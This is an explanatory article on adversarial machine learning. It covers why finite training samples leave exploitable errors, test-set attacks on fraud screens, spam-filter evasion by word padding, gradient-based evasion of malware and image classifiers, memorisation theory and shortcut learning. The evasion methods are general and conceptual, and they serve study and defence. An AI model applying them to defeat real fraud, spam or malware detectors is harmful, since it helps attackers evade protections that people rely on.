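# How attackers exploit the exceptions that finite training samples leave in learned rules

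## Learned rules, exceptions and what an attacker changes

Machine learning derives a decision rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. To screen payments for fraud, for example, a bank labels past payments as fraudulent or legitimate, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The result is a learned rule, a mapping from inputs to decisions, which the bank applies to unlabelled payments. Some decisions will be wrong, but these errors usually occur by chance and at a low rate, so the bank can budget for them. An attacker is any person or optimising process that deliberately searches for these errors. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them.

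### An unwritten pass rule

Robert Duin, a pattern recognition researcher, describes an early case on the blog 37steps. A university committee decided which physics students had passed the two-year first stage of their degree. It used 15 marks per student, each between 1 and 10, and had no written rule. A new member wondered whether anyone could work out the rule from several years of results. Duin's group took the records of hundreds of students, repeatedly split them into fitting and testing sets, and tried several types of classifier (a model that outputs one of a fixed set of labels, here pass or fail).

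The classifiers made few errors on the test students, and most of those were borderline cases. One exception was a student with many 9s and 10s but a 2 in a key course. The committee had passed this student, though nobody else in the data had passed with any mark below 5. The marks had been copied from handwritten files to paper tape, so Duin's group checked for a copying error, but found none. The committee would not explain its decision. Duin guesses that its members, who taught many of the students, saw no sense in holding a brilliant student back for half a year.

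That student is an exception, a real case in which a usually predictive pattern does not hold. A fitting procedure is unlikely to get such a case right, because one record among hundreds barely changes the fit, and a record in the test set does not change it at all. The student's marks were also far from everyone else's, so the classifiers could only apply the pattern they had learned from other students, among whom a 2 was associated with failing.

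Duin concludes that learning from or for exceptional examples is impossible, almost by definition. That is a little too strong, and he allows that a much larger dataset might have included a few more such students. Exceptions are individually rare, but together they can make up a good share of all cases, known as the long tail. However, more data would have helped only if the marks showed that this student should pass. If the committee acted on what it knew of the student as a person, the deciding fact was not among the 15 numbers, and another student with the same marks might have failed. In practice, Duin recommends a reject option, where the system refers a case so unlike the rest to a human expert instead of deciding it.

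### The error set

Any set of examples is drawn from a data distribution, written *p*, which gives how likely each case is to occur in ordinary use. Nobody knows *p*, so the developer works from a finite sample, fitting the model to one part and holding back the rest. The share of mistakes on the held-out part estimates how often the model will err on new cases. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), explains that this estimate depends on the training cases, the test cases and the cases that arrive after deployment all coming from the same distribution.

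Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, supply a convenient notation. The error set *E* contains every input on which the model's answer is wrong. Test error is the probability that a case drawn at random from *p* falls in it:

test error = μ(*E*) = P[*x* ∈ *E*], with *x* drawn from *p*

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses μ(*E*) for the measure of the error set, which is the set's size weighted by *p*. A region adds nothing to μ(*E*) if ordinary cases never fall there, even if it takes up a vast part of all possible inputs.

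Learning theory's guarantees apply to this weighted average. In the standard framework, probably approximately correct learning, a large enough sample and a competent fit guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rule's expected error is within ε of the lowest that its family of rules can achieve. Papernot and colleagues conclude that the rule can be badly wrong wherever *p* is small and still test well, and that even a model with 100% accuracy can be wrong throughout a region of probability zero.

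Some inputs, such as Duin's student, belong to *E* because of a real exception that appeared too rarely in the sample. Others belong to *E* only because of the fit. Suppose the committee had strictly failed everybody with a mark below 5, and the fitted model added up the marks and passed anyone with a high total. The model would pass the student with the 9s, the 10s and the 2, when the right answer was a fail. The strict committee's rule has no exception, but the model generalized wrongly to a region where it had no training examples. The same marks can therefore produce an error of either origin, and inspecting the model will not show which it is. To tell, one has to know the right answer and why it is right.

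That knowledge is often missing for real data. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) therefore used a controlled visual task with a known true boundary between the classes, and trained networks under conditions close to unlimited data. The ordinary test errors that remained tended to lie near the true boundary, on images that people also found harder. Errors that an attacker could find lay almost everywhere, and many were mistakes no person would make. When they confined the attacker to the data manifold, roughly the inputs that the task can produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest again tended to lie near the boundary. Most of the errors the attacker had exploited therefore came from how the networks fitted regions where the task produces no inputs, and a larger sample of the same kind would not have removed them. We cannot infer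 the proportions for photographs or payments from an artificial task.

### When someone chooses the inputs

All of this assumes that the cases a model sees do not depend on the model. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that essentially all data-mining algorithms of the time made this assumption, and that it is false in spam, fraud and intrusion detection, where adversaries alter the data to defeat the classifier. Methods that let the distribution drift over time do not solve the problem, because here the drift depends on the classifier.

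The attacker replaces *p* with their own distribution of inputs, *q*, and leaves *E* unchanged. The error rate that matters is then the probability that an input drawn from *q* lands in *E*. An attacker who knows a single usable member of *E* can make this probability 1 by sending only that input, however small μ(*E*) was.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen or altered so that the model gets it wrong. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that an input is adversarial because of who supplied it, whether or not it looks odd or was altered from another input. For example, people with no apparent expertise fooled a phone app that judged whether a photograph showed a hot dog. They did it for fun, some with a dachshund in a hot-dog costume and others with an unaltered granola bar or traffic cone.

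Suppose a fraud screen misses 1 in 1,000 fraudulent payments. If fraud makes up 1% of all payments, these misses add just 1 in 100,000 to the overall error rate, and the bank might well consider the screen excellent. Such a miss rate is plausible. *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004) found that most spam filters of that period levelled off at one error in 1,000 messages, counting both missed spam and legitimate mail marked as spam. If a fraudster submits payments drawn independently from the usual distribution of fraud, the chance that the screen catches the first *n* of them is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 9.5% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after about 3,000. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. The attacker doesn't need to alter any payments, and every model with a non-zero test error is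 vulnerable.

So far the fraudster has gained nothing on average, since one payment in 1,000 gets through, the same rate as in the test. The fraudster gains by remembering which payment got through and repeating it. If the screen always gives the same input the same answer, a payment with the same features will get through every time. In 10,000 submissions, a fraudster who keeps drawing at random can expect 10 successes, while one who repeats the first success can expect about 9,000, because finding it takes roughly 1,000 submissions. The screen's test error is still one in 1,000, but the screen misses about nine in ten of this fraudster's payments, and that share approaches 100% as the fraudster submits more.

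Real tries are seldom independent. A fraudster whose first hundred payments failed is probably sending variations on one bad idea, which lowers the 63% chance, but a fraudster who learns from each refusal raises it. Being able to repeat a successful attack matters more than either effect. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argues in a passage of his own that the number of errors is in most cases irrelevant, and that security depends on factors such as whether errors are easy to find, common to many models and highly repeatable. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, consider repeatability from the spammer's side. A trick keeps working if the spammer is lucky and the filter's owner never retrains on the message that got through, or if the trick is strong enough that retraining on the message does not help.

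### What holds the attacker back

A fraudster with unlimited free tries and no constraint on what to send would beat almost any fraud screen. Every real attacker has limits, and a threat model is a description of those limits in terms of what a given attacker wants, knows and can change.

An attacker may have the complete model, or may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers, perhaps only a few times before the site closes the account. Full access is plausible because companies ship models inside phones, and a determined owner may be able to extract them. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) doubt that any attacker has no knowledge at all. Anyone attacking a malware detector at least knows that it detects malware and has some idea of what kinds of features it must examine.

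Changing an input also has a cost for the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues write the cost of turning *x* into *x′* as W(*x*, *x′*), and their attacker makes the change only when this cost is smaller than the gain from fooling the classifier. Part of the cost is that a change can make the input less useful to the attacker. A spammer needs an advertisement that still sells, and a virus writer needs a program that still runs. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border to get past a copyright detector, because viewers will tolerate these changes, but the stream must still show the match. A thief trying to get past the face lock on a stolen phone has no such constraint and can show it anything.

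Much of the early research on image classifiers assumed that the attacker starts from a random picture and may change it only imperceptibly. In 2018, Gilmer's group looked for a real system whose attacker would face that restriction and found no compelling example. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Biggio and Roli likewise say the main misconception about evasion is that the changes should be minimal. Tiny changes are useful for testing how a model behaves, but attackers have no general reason to limit themselves to them.

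The order of moves also matters. Usually the defender deploys the model first and the attacker adapts to it. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of its output and train on them.

An attacker with access to the training data can instead plant or relabel examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. Researchers call this poisoning, and they call the use of misleading inputs against a finished model evasion. Poisoning adds errors to the model, while evasion exploits the errors that remain even when nobody has tampered with the data or the training. The distinction is less clear when a system keeps retraining on the inputs it receives, because those inputs become training data.

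### From spam filters to images, 2004 to 2013

Biggio and Roli date the start of the field to work on spam in 2004. In January of that year, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the mail filter POPFile, gave a talk at MIT on how to beat a filter. According to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself one message 10,000 times, padding each copy with random words, and used the copies that got through to train a second filter, which tuned the choice of padding. His search resembled the fraudster's, but used learning instead of plain repetition.

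Wittel and Wu tried a cruder version on two filters in 2004, padding a short spam message with random words to make 1,000 variants at each padding length. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes classed 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate mail, while CRM114 let none through at any length. Training SpamBayes on the original, unpadded message reduced the 943 only to 735. Both programs are two decades old, so the counts don't measure how current filters perform. But the difference between them still shows that a filter's errors depend on its particular model and training data, so a trick that works against one filter may be useless against another.

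In the same year, Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest as a formal game, worked out which change would get an attacker past the filter with the least effort, and built a filter that anticipates that change. Their game assumed that each side knew everything about the other. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and gave efficient methods an attacker could use to reverse engineer a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features.

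Non-linear classifiers can also be evaded, although for some years it seemed they might be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion of a non-linear detector for malicious PDF files had worked on only 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the non-linearity. Biggio and his colleagues suspected that the attack was strong enough only for linear models. They instead followed the gradient, the direction in which a classifier's score changes fastest, and evaded non-linear classifiers, including neural networks and classifiers of handwritten digits. Inputs worked out on a stand-in model often succeeded against the real target as well, an effect known as transfer. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to defeat PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust. This account comes from Biggio and Roli, who are describing their own work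 and are keen to establish who was first, but the low success rate reported in 2013 did turn out to reflect the weakness of the attack.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues made the parallel discovery for deep networks that recognise objects in photographs, in work that Biggio and Roli date to 2014. They wanted to see what the networks had picked up on and were not thinking about security, so they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected the object's shape or the background to be visibly transformed.

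## Why a finite sample leaves exceptions unlearned

Some errors occur only because the training sample was finite. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) used a mathematical model to determine how many of these errors even the best learner must make, and what a learner should do with a kind of case that appeared only once in the sample.

### Subpopulations and their frequencies

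Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, groups of similar cases that share a label. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. This long-tailed pattern appears in image collections where people have labelled the finer categories by hand. People may not recognise a subpopulation as a category, because similarity depends on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs.

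The simplest version has *N* subpopulations, each with a frequency and a label. Each frequency is drawn at random from a fixed list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. The labels come from a separate random draw. The learner receives *n* labelled cases and must predict the labels of new ones. It may start with rough information about how the frequencies are spread, but not about which subpopulations are common.

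Feldman's central assumption is that, for many subpopulations, the learner cannot work out the label from what it knows about the others. In the extreme version, all labels are equally likely regardless of the other subpopulations' labels, so the learner can only guess the label of a subpopulation it has never seen. One example is enough to learn that label, because the whole subpopulation shares it. Real data are rarely this extreme. An unfamiliar finch, for example, looks much like other birds. But Feldman's argument requires only that a sizeable share of subpopulations be hard to predict, either because the true pattern is too complex to learn from the sample or because no feasible computation would find it.

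### What the best learner still gets wrong

Feldman's main numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and a sample of 50,000 cases. Their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. The most common subpopulation makes up about 9% of all cases, and the rarest about one case in 570,000.

Although the sample has as many cases as there are subpopulations, these frequencies imply that roughly 37,000 subpopulations do not appear in it. Of the fewer than 13,000 that do, about 8,500 appear exactly once, and these account for the 17% of the sample that Feldman reports.

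That 17% is also an estimate of how often new cases will come from subpopulations that the sample missed. To see why, set aside one case from the sample. If no other case belongs to its subpopulation, then a learner with only the remaining 49,999 would be meeting that subpopulation for the first time. This is true of 17% of the cases, so it should be true of about 17% of new cases as well. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. In Feldman's model, with α for the frequency of a subpopulation and the means taken over all subpopulations, the two quantities are:

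share of the sample that appears once = *N* × mean[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

chance that a new case is from an unseen subpopulation = *N* × mean[α(1 − α)ⁿ]

They differ by a single factor of 1 − α, which for a rare subpopulation is almost exactly 1.

With ten equally likely classes, a guess is wrong nine times in ten. The best possible learner is right on new cases from every subpopulation in the sample and has to guess on the other 17%. It therefore errs on 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%, of new cases, which is the optimum Feldman reports. No algorithm can do better, because the sample has no labels for the subpopulations it misses.

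The error set *E* has measure μ(*E*) = 15%, and all of it lies in subpopulations that the sample missed. An attacker who knows only which subpopulation is the rarest can look for an error there, without access to the model, by submitting a case from that subpopulation. There is a 92% chance that a sample of 50,000 contained no example of it, so the model will be wrong with a probability of about 82%. A fraudster who invents a scheme that hardly anyone has tried is doing roughly the same thing.

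More data helps, though slowly at first, and resisting an attacker requires even more. With the same frequencies, doubling the sample to 100,000 cases lowers the optimum from 15% to about 10.5%, and reaching 2% takes 500,000 cases. These figures assume that the number of subpopulations stays at 50,000, but a developer seldom knows how many kinds of case there are.

### Whether to trust a single example

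A learner faces a harder choice with the 8,500 subpopulations that appear once. It can fit each lone label, or treat the example as a fluke and follow the general pattern. Classical advice favours the general pattern, because fitting every outlier and mislabelled record is the standard example of overfitting. But the deep networks that Feldman surveyed in 2019 typically fitted 95 to 100% of their training labels, even when their test accuracy was only 50 to 80%.

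To say exactly what such a network has done, Feldman defines memorisation by leaving the example out. For a learning algorithm *A*, a sample *S*, and the *i*-th example in it, with input *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*:

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = P[*h*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*] − P[*h′*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*]

Here *h* is a model trained on all of *S*, *h′* is a model trained on *S* without that example, and the probabilities reflect the randomness in training. Suppose a classifier passes Duin's brilliant student in 95 of 100 training runs that include the student's record, and in 5 of 100 runs that leave it out. The score is 0.9, so the algorithm has memorised the label. A student with uniformly good marks would pass either way, so the memorisation score would be close to 0. The definition covers only labels, so it is narrower than the everyday sense in which a language model memorises a passage of text. The average score over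 the sample is essentially the gap between test error and training error. A network that fits all its training labels and gets 76% of new cases right therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

Whether memorising a lone example is worthwhile depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the frequency is about 1/*n*, here one in 50,000, the learner will correctly classify about one future case in 50,000 that it would otherwise have had to guess. Each gain is tiny, but there are thousands of such subpopulations. If the frequency is far lower, the example is an outlier, and memorising it gains practically nothing because similar cases will almost never appear again. The learner cannot tell these two situations apart, because the sample contains one example in both.

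An artificial distribution from the same paper illustrates the difficulty. Half of all cases come from *n*/2 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/*n*, and the other half from *n*²/2 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/*n*². For *n* = 50,000, that means 25,000 subpopulations worth learning and 1.25 billion outliers. Of the examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation in the sample, about 27% belong to the 25,000. A learner that knew the frequencies could ignore the outliers while losing almost no accuracy, but one with only the sample has to memorise all the lone examples to benefit from the 27%.

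Feldman's theorem puts a price on refusing to do so:

expected error ≥ optimum + τ₁ × *k*

where *k* is the expected number of once-seen training examples that the trained model gets wrong, and

τ₁ = mean[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / mean[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once in a sample of *n* examples with probability *n*α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once. In the Zipf example it is 0.47/*n*, about five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. If a learner guesses on all 8,500 examples that are the only ones from their subpopulations, it gets 90% of them wrong. Its error on new cases then rises by 8,500 × 0.9 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points, from 15% to 22%.

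The error added by ignoring lone examples depends on the long tail. If every subpopulation were either much more common than 1/*n* or much rarer, τ₁ would be negligible and a learner could ignore lone examples with almost no added error. If a lone example's recorded label is more likely to be right than any alternative by a margin κ, ignoring it adds κ times as much error as it would if the label were certain. A learner in a mostly clean dataset should therefore memorise some labels that happen to be wrong. In a well-represented subpopulation, however, the neighbouring examples show the right answer, and memorising a wrong label can do harm.

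Two photographs are almost never identical, so Feldman extends the theorem to subpopulations of many different inputs. The extension requires that fitting one member also changes the model's predictions for the others, and the bound weakens in proportion as this effect weakens. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training example, meet this requirement when each subpopulation forms a tight cluster. Feldman thinks deep networks probably meet it too. The requirement is important for understanding attacks because a model can fit the one example it saw and still get a slightly different case wrong, depending on which of the many rules that fit the sample it has learned.

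### Memorised examples in trained networks

The theorem is hard to check directly because nobody knows the true subpopulation frequencies of photographs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested one of its consequences instead. If the theory is right, the network should memorise many training images that each greatly affect its accuracy on a particular test image but have little effect on the rest.

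Leaving out one image at a time would have required millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. They instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training set. They used 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each training image was missing from about 30% of the networks, so they could compare those networks with the ones that had seen it. Comparing them on the training image itself gave its memorisation score, while comparing them on a test image gave the training image's influence on that test image.

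A training image and a test image counted as linked if they belonged to the same class, the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and training on it raised the model's chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Linked pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
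| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has few linked pairs, which fits the theory, because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

Feldman and Zhang then removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Accuracy on those images was bound to fall somewhat, because they had been selected for their sensitivity to the removed images. But these test images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so each removed image had helped with a few rare test cases and almost nothing else.

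Part of the effect is an artefact of the dataset. Image pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or shots from the same series, a known flaw of CIFAR-100 in particular. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and these mostly showed similar objects in unrelated photographs, as the theory requires.

On CIFAR-100, networks of different designs memorised much the same images and relied on many of the same pairs. Models trained on the same data therefore probably have gaps in the same places, which would make an attack on one easier to reuse on another. Feldman and Zhang did not test attacks, and their experiments cover only image classifiers from 2020.

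### Small disjuncts

Researchers in rule learning had noticed a similar pattern three decades earlier. A decision tree or rule learner describes a class as a set of alternative rules, and a case belongs to the class if it satisfies any of them. Each rule is called a disjunct, and a small disjunct correctly classifies only a few training examples. *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989) named the problem. Small disjuncts make far more mistakes than large ones, yet a learner that drops them all loses accuracy.

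Weiss and Hirsh, in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts* (2000), measured the effect on 30 datasets, mostly with the decision-tree program C4.5. In one dataset, the program has to predict the party of each of 435 members of the US House of Representatives from their votes. The tree had 50 disjuncts, or rules, of which 45 correctly classified fewer than ten training examples each. The disjuncts that correctly classified four or fewer accounted for 5.1% of the correct test predictions and 73% of the errors. Since the overall error rate was 6.9%, about half of these disjuncts' predictions were wrong, compared with about 2% for the rest of the tree.

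To compare datasets, Weiss and Hirsh used a score that is 0 when errors are spread evenly over rules of all sizes and approaches 100 when all errors come from the smallest rules. The score averaged 47 over the 30 datasets. The ten datasets with the highest scores, all above 55, were also the ten with error rates below 10%. Enlarging the training set raised the score in 27 of the 30. On the House votes dataset, nine times as much training data lowered the error rate from 8.5% to 6.9% and raised the score from 63 to 85. So when the error rate was lower, the remaining errors tended to be more concentrated in rare cases, which helps an attacker who can choose which cases to submit.

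The rules are simple enough to inspect, but inspecting them does not reveal which are right. Weiss's earlier *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* (1995) traced the higher error rate to wrong labels, noisy or missing attributes, and too few training examples. Weiss and Hirsh suspected that learning from noisy data is hard largely because true exceptions cannot be told apart from noise. Feldman later stated this problem as a theorem. The percentages do not carry over to neural networks, which have no disjuncts to count. Feldman and Zhang's linked pairs are the closest modern equivalent.

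### New combinations of familiar features

The argument so far assumes that a learner can only guess about a subpopulation missing from its sample. This assumption is the most open to challenge, because many new cases are just new combinations of familiar features. For example, someone who has seen tractors and violet things will recognise a violet tractor.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that memorisation is useful more widely than Feldman's model suggests. In their setting, each case contains a handful of features from a very long list of mostly rare features, and the right answer is a weighted sum of the features present. The sample has fewer cases than the list has features. Among the weightings that fit the sample best, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest weights overall.

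The proof relies on most training cases containing at most one rare feature. The many cases with none determine the weights of the common features. In a case with exactly one rare feature, subtracting the contribution of the common features from the answer then leaves the contribution of the rare one. A single appearance is therefore enough to learn its weight, exactly if the answers contain no noise and approximately if they do. With noise of variance σ², a test case that combines *t* rare features, each seen once and never together, has an expected squared error of roughly σ²*t*. A feature that never appeared in training gets a weight of zero, which also adds to the error.

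Zhou and colleagues also trained small networks to add up three handwritten digits. They added ten characters from another collection to the training set, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and showed each only once. Every test case contained two of these characters, a combination that appeared in no training case. Networks that processed the three images separately before combining the results had a test loss between 0.14 and 0.18. A network that mixed the images from its first layer had a test loss of 23, although it too had fitted the training set almost perfectly. The ability to handle new combinations of memorised characters therefore depended on the network's design as well as on what it had memorised.

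The test reused the ten drawings from training, so it shows that the networks could combine memorised images, but not whether they would have recognised a new drawing of the same character. In a related experiment, the rare item was the digit 9 and the test used new handwritten 9s. The networks that processed images separately again did well, but in this experiment the networks could learn from more than one 9. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only weighted sums and that the networks were small. They also cite recent work suggesting that language models can combine skills to some extent.

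Even so, given the reply, Feldman's 15% is best read as the error of the best possible learner when the rest of the data gives no information about an unseen subpopulation's label. When labels can be inferred from familiar parts, a learner may get much of the unseen 17% right.

Combination does not help with a real exception such as Duin's student, because there the parts do not combine in the usual way. It can also create errors where no real exception exists, as with the model that added up marks under the strict committee. Zhou and colleagues note that memorisation can also hurt combination when a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to coincide with something irrelevant. In a model like theirs, one wrong record would then distort the answer for every combination that includes the feature.

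### When developers limit memorisation

Developers often restrict memorisation, deliberately or as a side effect. Regularisation penalises complicated fits. Compression shrinks a model so that it needs less memory and computing power. Differential privacy protects the people in the sample by guaranteeing that changing one person's record barely changes the output of the training algorithm. Lone examples are the hardest to fit under any of these restrictions, because the model has to change for one record.

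The limit for differential privacy follows almost directly from the definition. With a privacy parameter ε, changing one label can multiply the probability of any prediction by at most *e*^ε, ignoring a small allowance in some versions of the definition. If ten labels are equally likely beforehand, the model will give a lone example its correct label with a probability of at most 0.1 × *e*^ε. At ε = 1, this limit is 27% for any differentially private algorithm.

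Feldman calculates how much such limits raise the error for different parts of a population. Suppose that no example may have a memorisation score above 0.5, and that there are ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. With 50,000 training examples, the best achievable error is 1.8% and the limit adds at least 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the best achievable error is 11.3% and the limit adds at least 3.5 points. If these are the majority and minority in one dataset of 60,000, the minimum added error is more than twice as large for the minority, whose best achievable error was already about six times as high. Feldman cites consistent measurements from 2019 and 2020, in which private training and compression both reduced accuracy unevenly across subgroups, with the greatest losses on atypical examples.

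Newer evidence on the effect of regularisation comes from the ten-character experiment, which Zhou and colleagues repeated with strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. For the networks that processed images separately, test loss on pairs of once-seen characters rose to between 5 and 16 times its previous value. Their training loss rose only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, so a developer who watched only training loss would hardly have noticed the change.

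Limiting memorisation can also improve a model. Weiss and Hirsh tried pruning, which removes small disjuncts and leaves their cases to larger rules. On the House votes data, pruning cut the number of disjuncts with fewer than ten examples from 45 to 7 and lowered the error rate from 6.9% to 5.3%. Across all 30 datasets, the average error rate fell from 18.4% to 17.5%, although it rose on those where errors had been least concentrated. This is compatible with Feldman's theorem, which applies when the lone label is the best available guess. In the House data, a larger rule evidently often gave a better guess than a rule based on one or two members. Pruning reduced the average concentration of errors only from 47 to 33.5, so the underlying problem remained.

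A developer would ideally suppress the noise and keep the valid rare cases. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) complain that current methods fail to separate the two, so privacy techniques meant to suppress noise also discard valid cases that matter for fairness. Feldman's argument explains why counting examples cannot separate them, but other information sometimes can. Li and colleagues describe checks of whether differently trained models agree on an example and how far accuracy on it drops under attack, on the assumption that valid rare cases are more stable than outliers. They also warn that memorising atypical examples, which improves accuracy on rare subpopulations, can leave a model less robust to adversarial changes.

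## Which of the rules that fit the data a model learns

Suppose that, in the strict committee's records, the students with a mark below 5 were also exactly the ones with low totals. Then a rule that fails anyone with a mark below 5 fits the records as well as a rule that fails anyone with a low total. Held-out students from the same years would probably not distinguish the rules either. The rules disagree only about a student with a high total and one mark below 5, and the sample has no such student. Which rule gets such a student wrong depends on whether the strict committee or the real one decides.

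### How training settles on one rule

A neural network usually starts from random weights, and the training algorithm adjusts them in small steps until the outputs match the labels. The algorithm stops at one rule that fits, without comparing it with others that also fit.

A network's design affects which rule it learns. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two. A network could solve this task by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People use shape, but this network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the answer. It was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel position, which makes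 location easy to use. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the network from learning the location rule.

The rule a model learns also depends on where the fitting starts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard epidemic model, which has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of *D* days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, and only this difference can be estimated from the case counts. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second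 less than 5%. The fitting procedure returns a different pair depending on the value of *D* it started from.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out cases from the training distribution. The error sets of these models have nearly the same measure μ(*E*) but can contain different inputs.

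To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then ran stress tests on all 50, using images that differ from the training images in a particular way. Some images were ordinary test images with a strong distortion added, and others came from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table also covers 30 versions of BiT, a larger model with broader training, discussed below.

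| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | Standard deviation between models | BiT, mean accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

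The 50 ResNets were almost equally accurate on ordinary images. On pixelated images, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, which typically means the best of 50 models scores about 11 points above the worst. A model's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones.

The ResNets often disagreed about individual ObjectNet images, even though their averages on ObjectNet look stable by comparison. On average, a pair of the ResNets gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. Part of the increase is to be expected, because models that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones.

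The same thing happened in systems closer to practical use. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. A similar test of a skin-condition model across skin types was less conclusive, since chance could explain most of the variation. One hundred versions of the language model BERT scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on judging how similar two sentences are, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. These spreads probably understate the problem, because changing the seed explores only some of the rules that would fit.

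Even without underspecification, a model can learn the wrong rule, because the sample may favour a rule that fails in the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things the pictures did not show, in which case the most accurate rule for those pictures would have to use the ink, but a new patient's picture would have none. Any model that fits such data well will tend to have this fault, whatever its seed. An attacker can therefore expect to reuse such an error against other models, whereas an error that depends on the seed may work against only one.

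### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

The ink is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the sample but does not make the label true. Grass is another, because most photographs of cows show grassland and a network can do well by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which networks failed to recognise cows on a beach. A network may also label a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

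A photograph of a cow on a beach breaks the pattern that links cows with grass but fits the pattern that links cows with a certain shape. Only a model that has learned to rely on grass would therefore misclassify it, and training that model on more photographs of cows in fields would not correct the error.

Shortcuts help attackers because the cues a model relies on are often easy to add or remove. Hava Siegelmann, who started a US military research programme on deceptive inputs, told *Communications of the ACM* that a vision system had classified a tank covered in tiny pictures of cows as a herd. She gave no measurements, but the trick could plausibly work on a model that relies on local detail.

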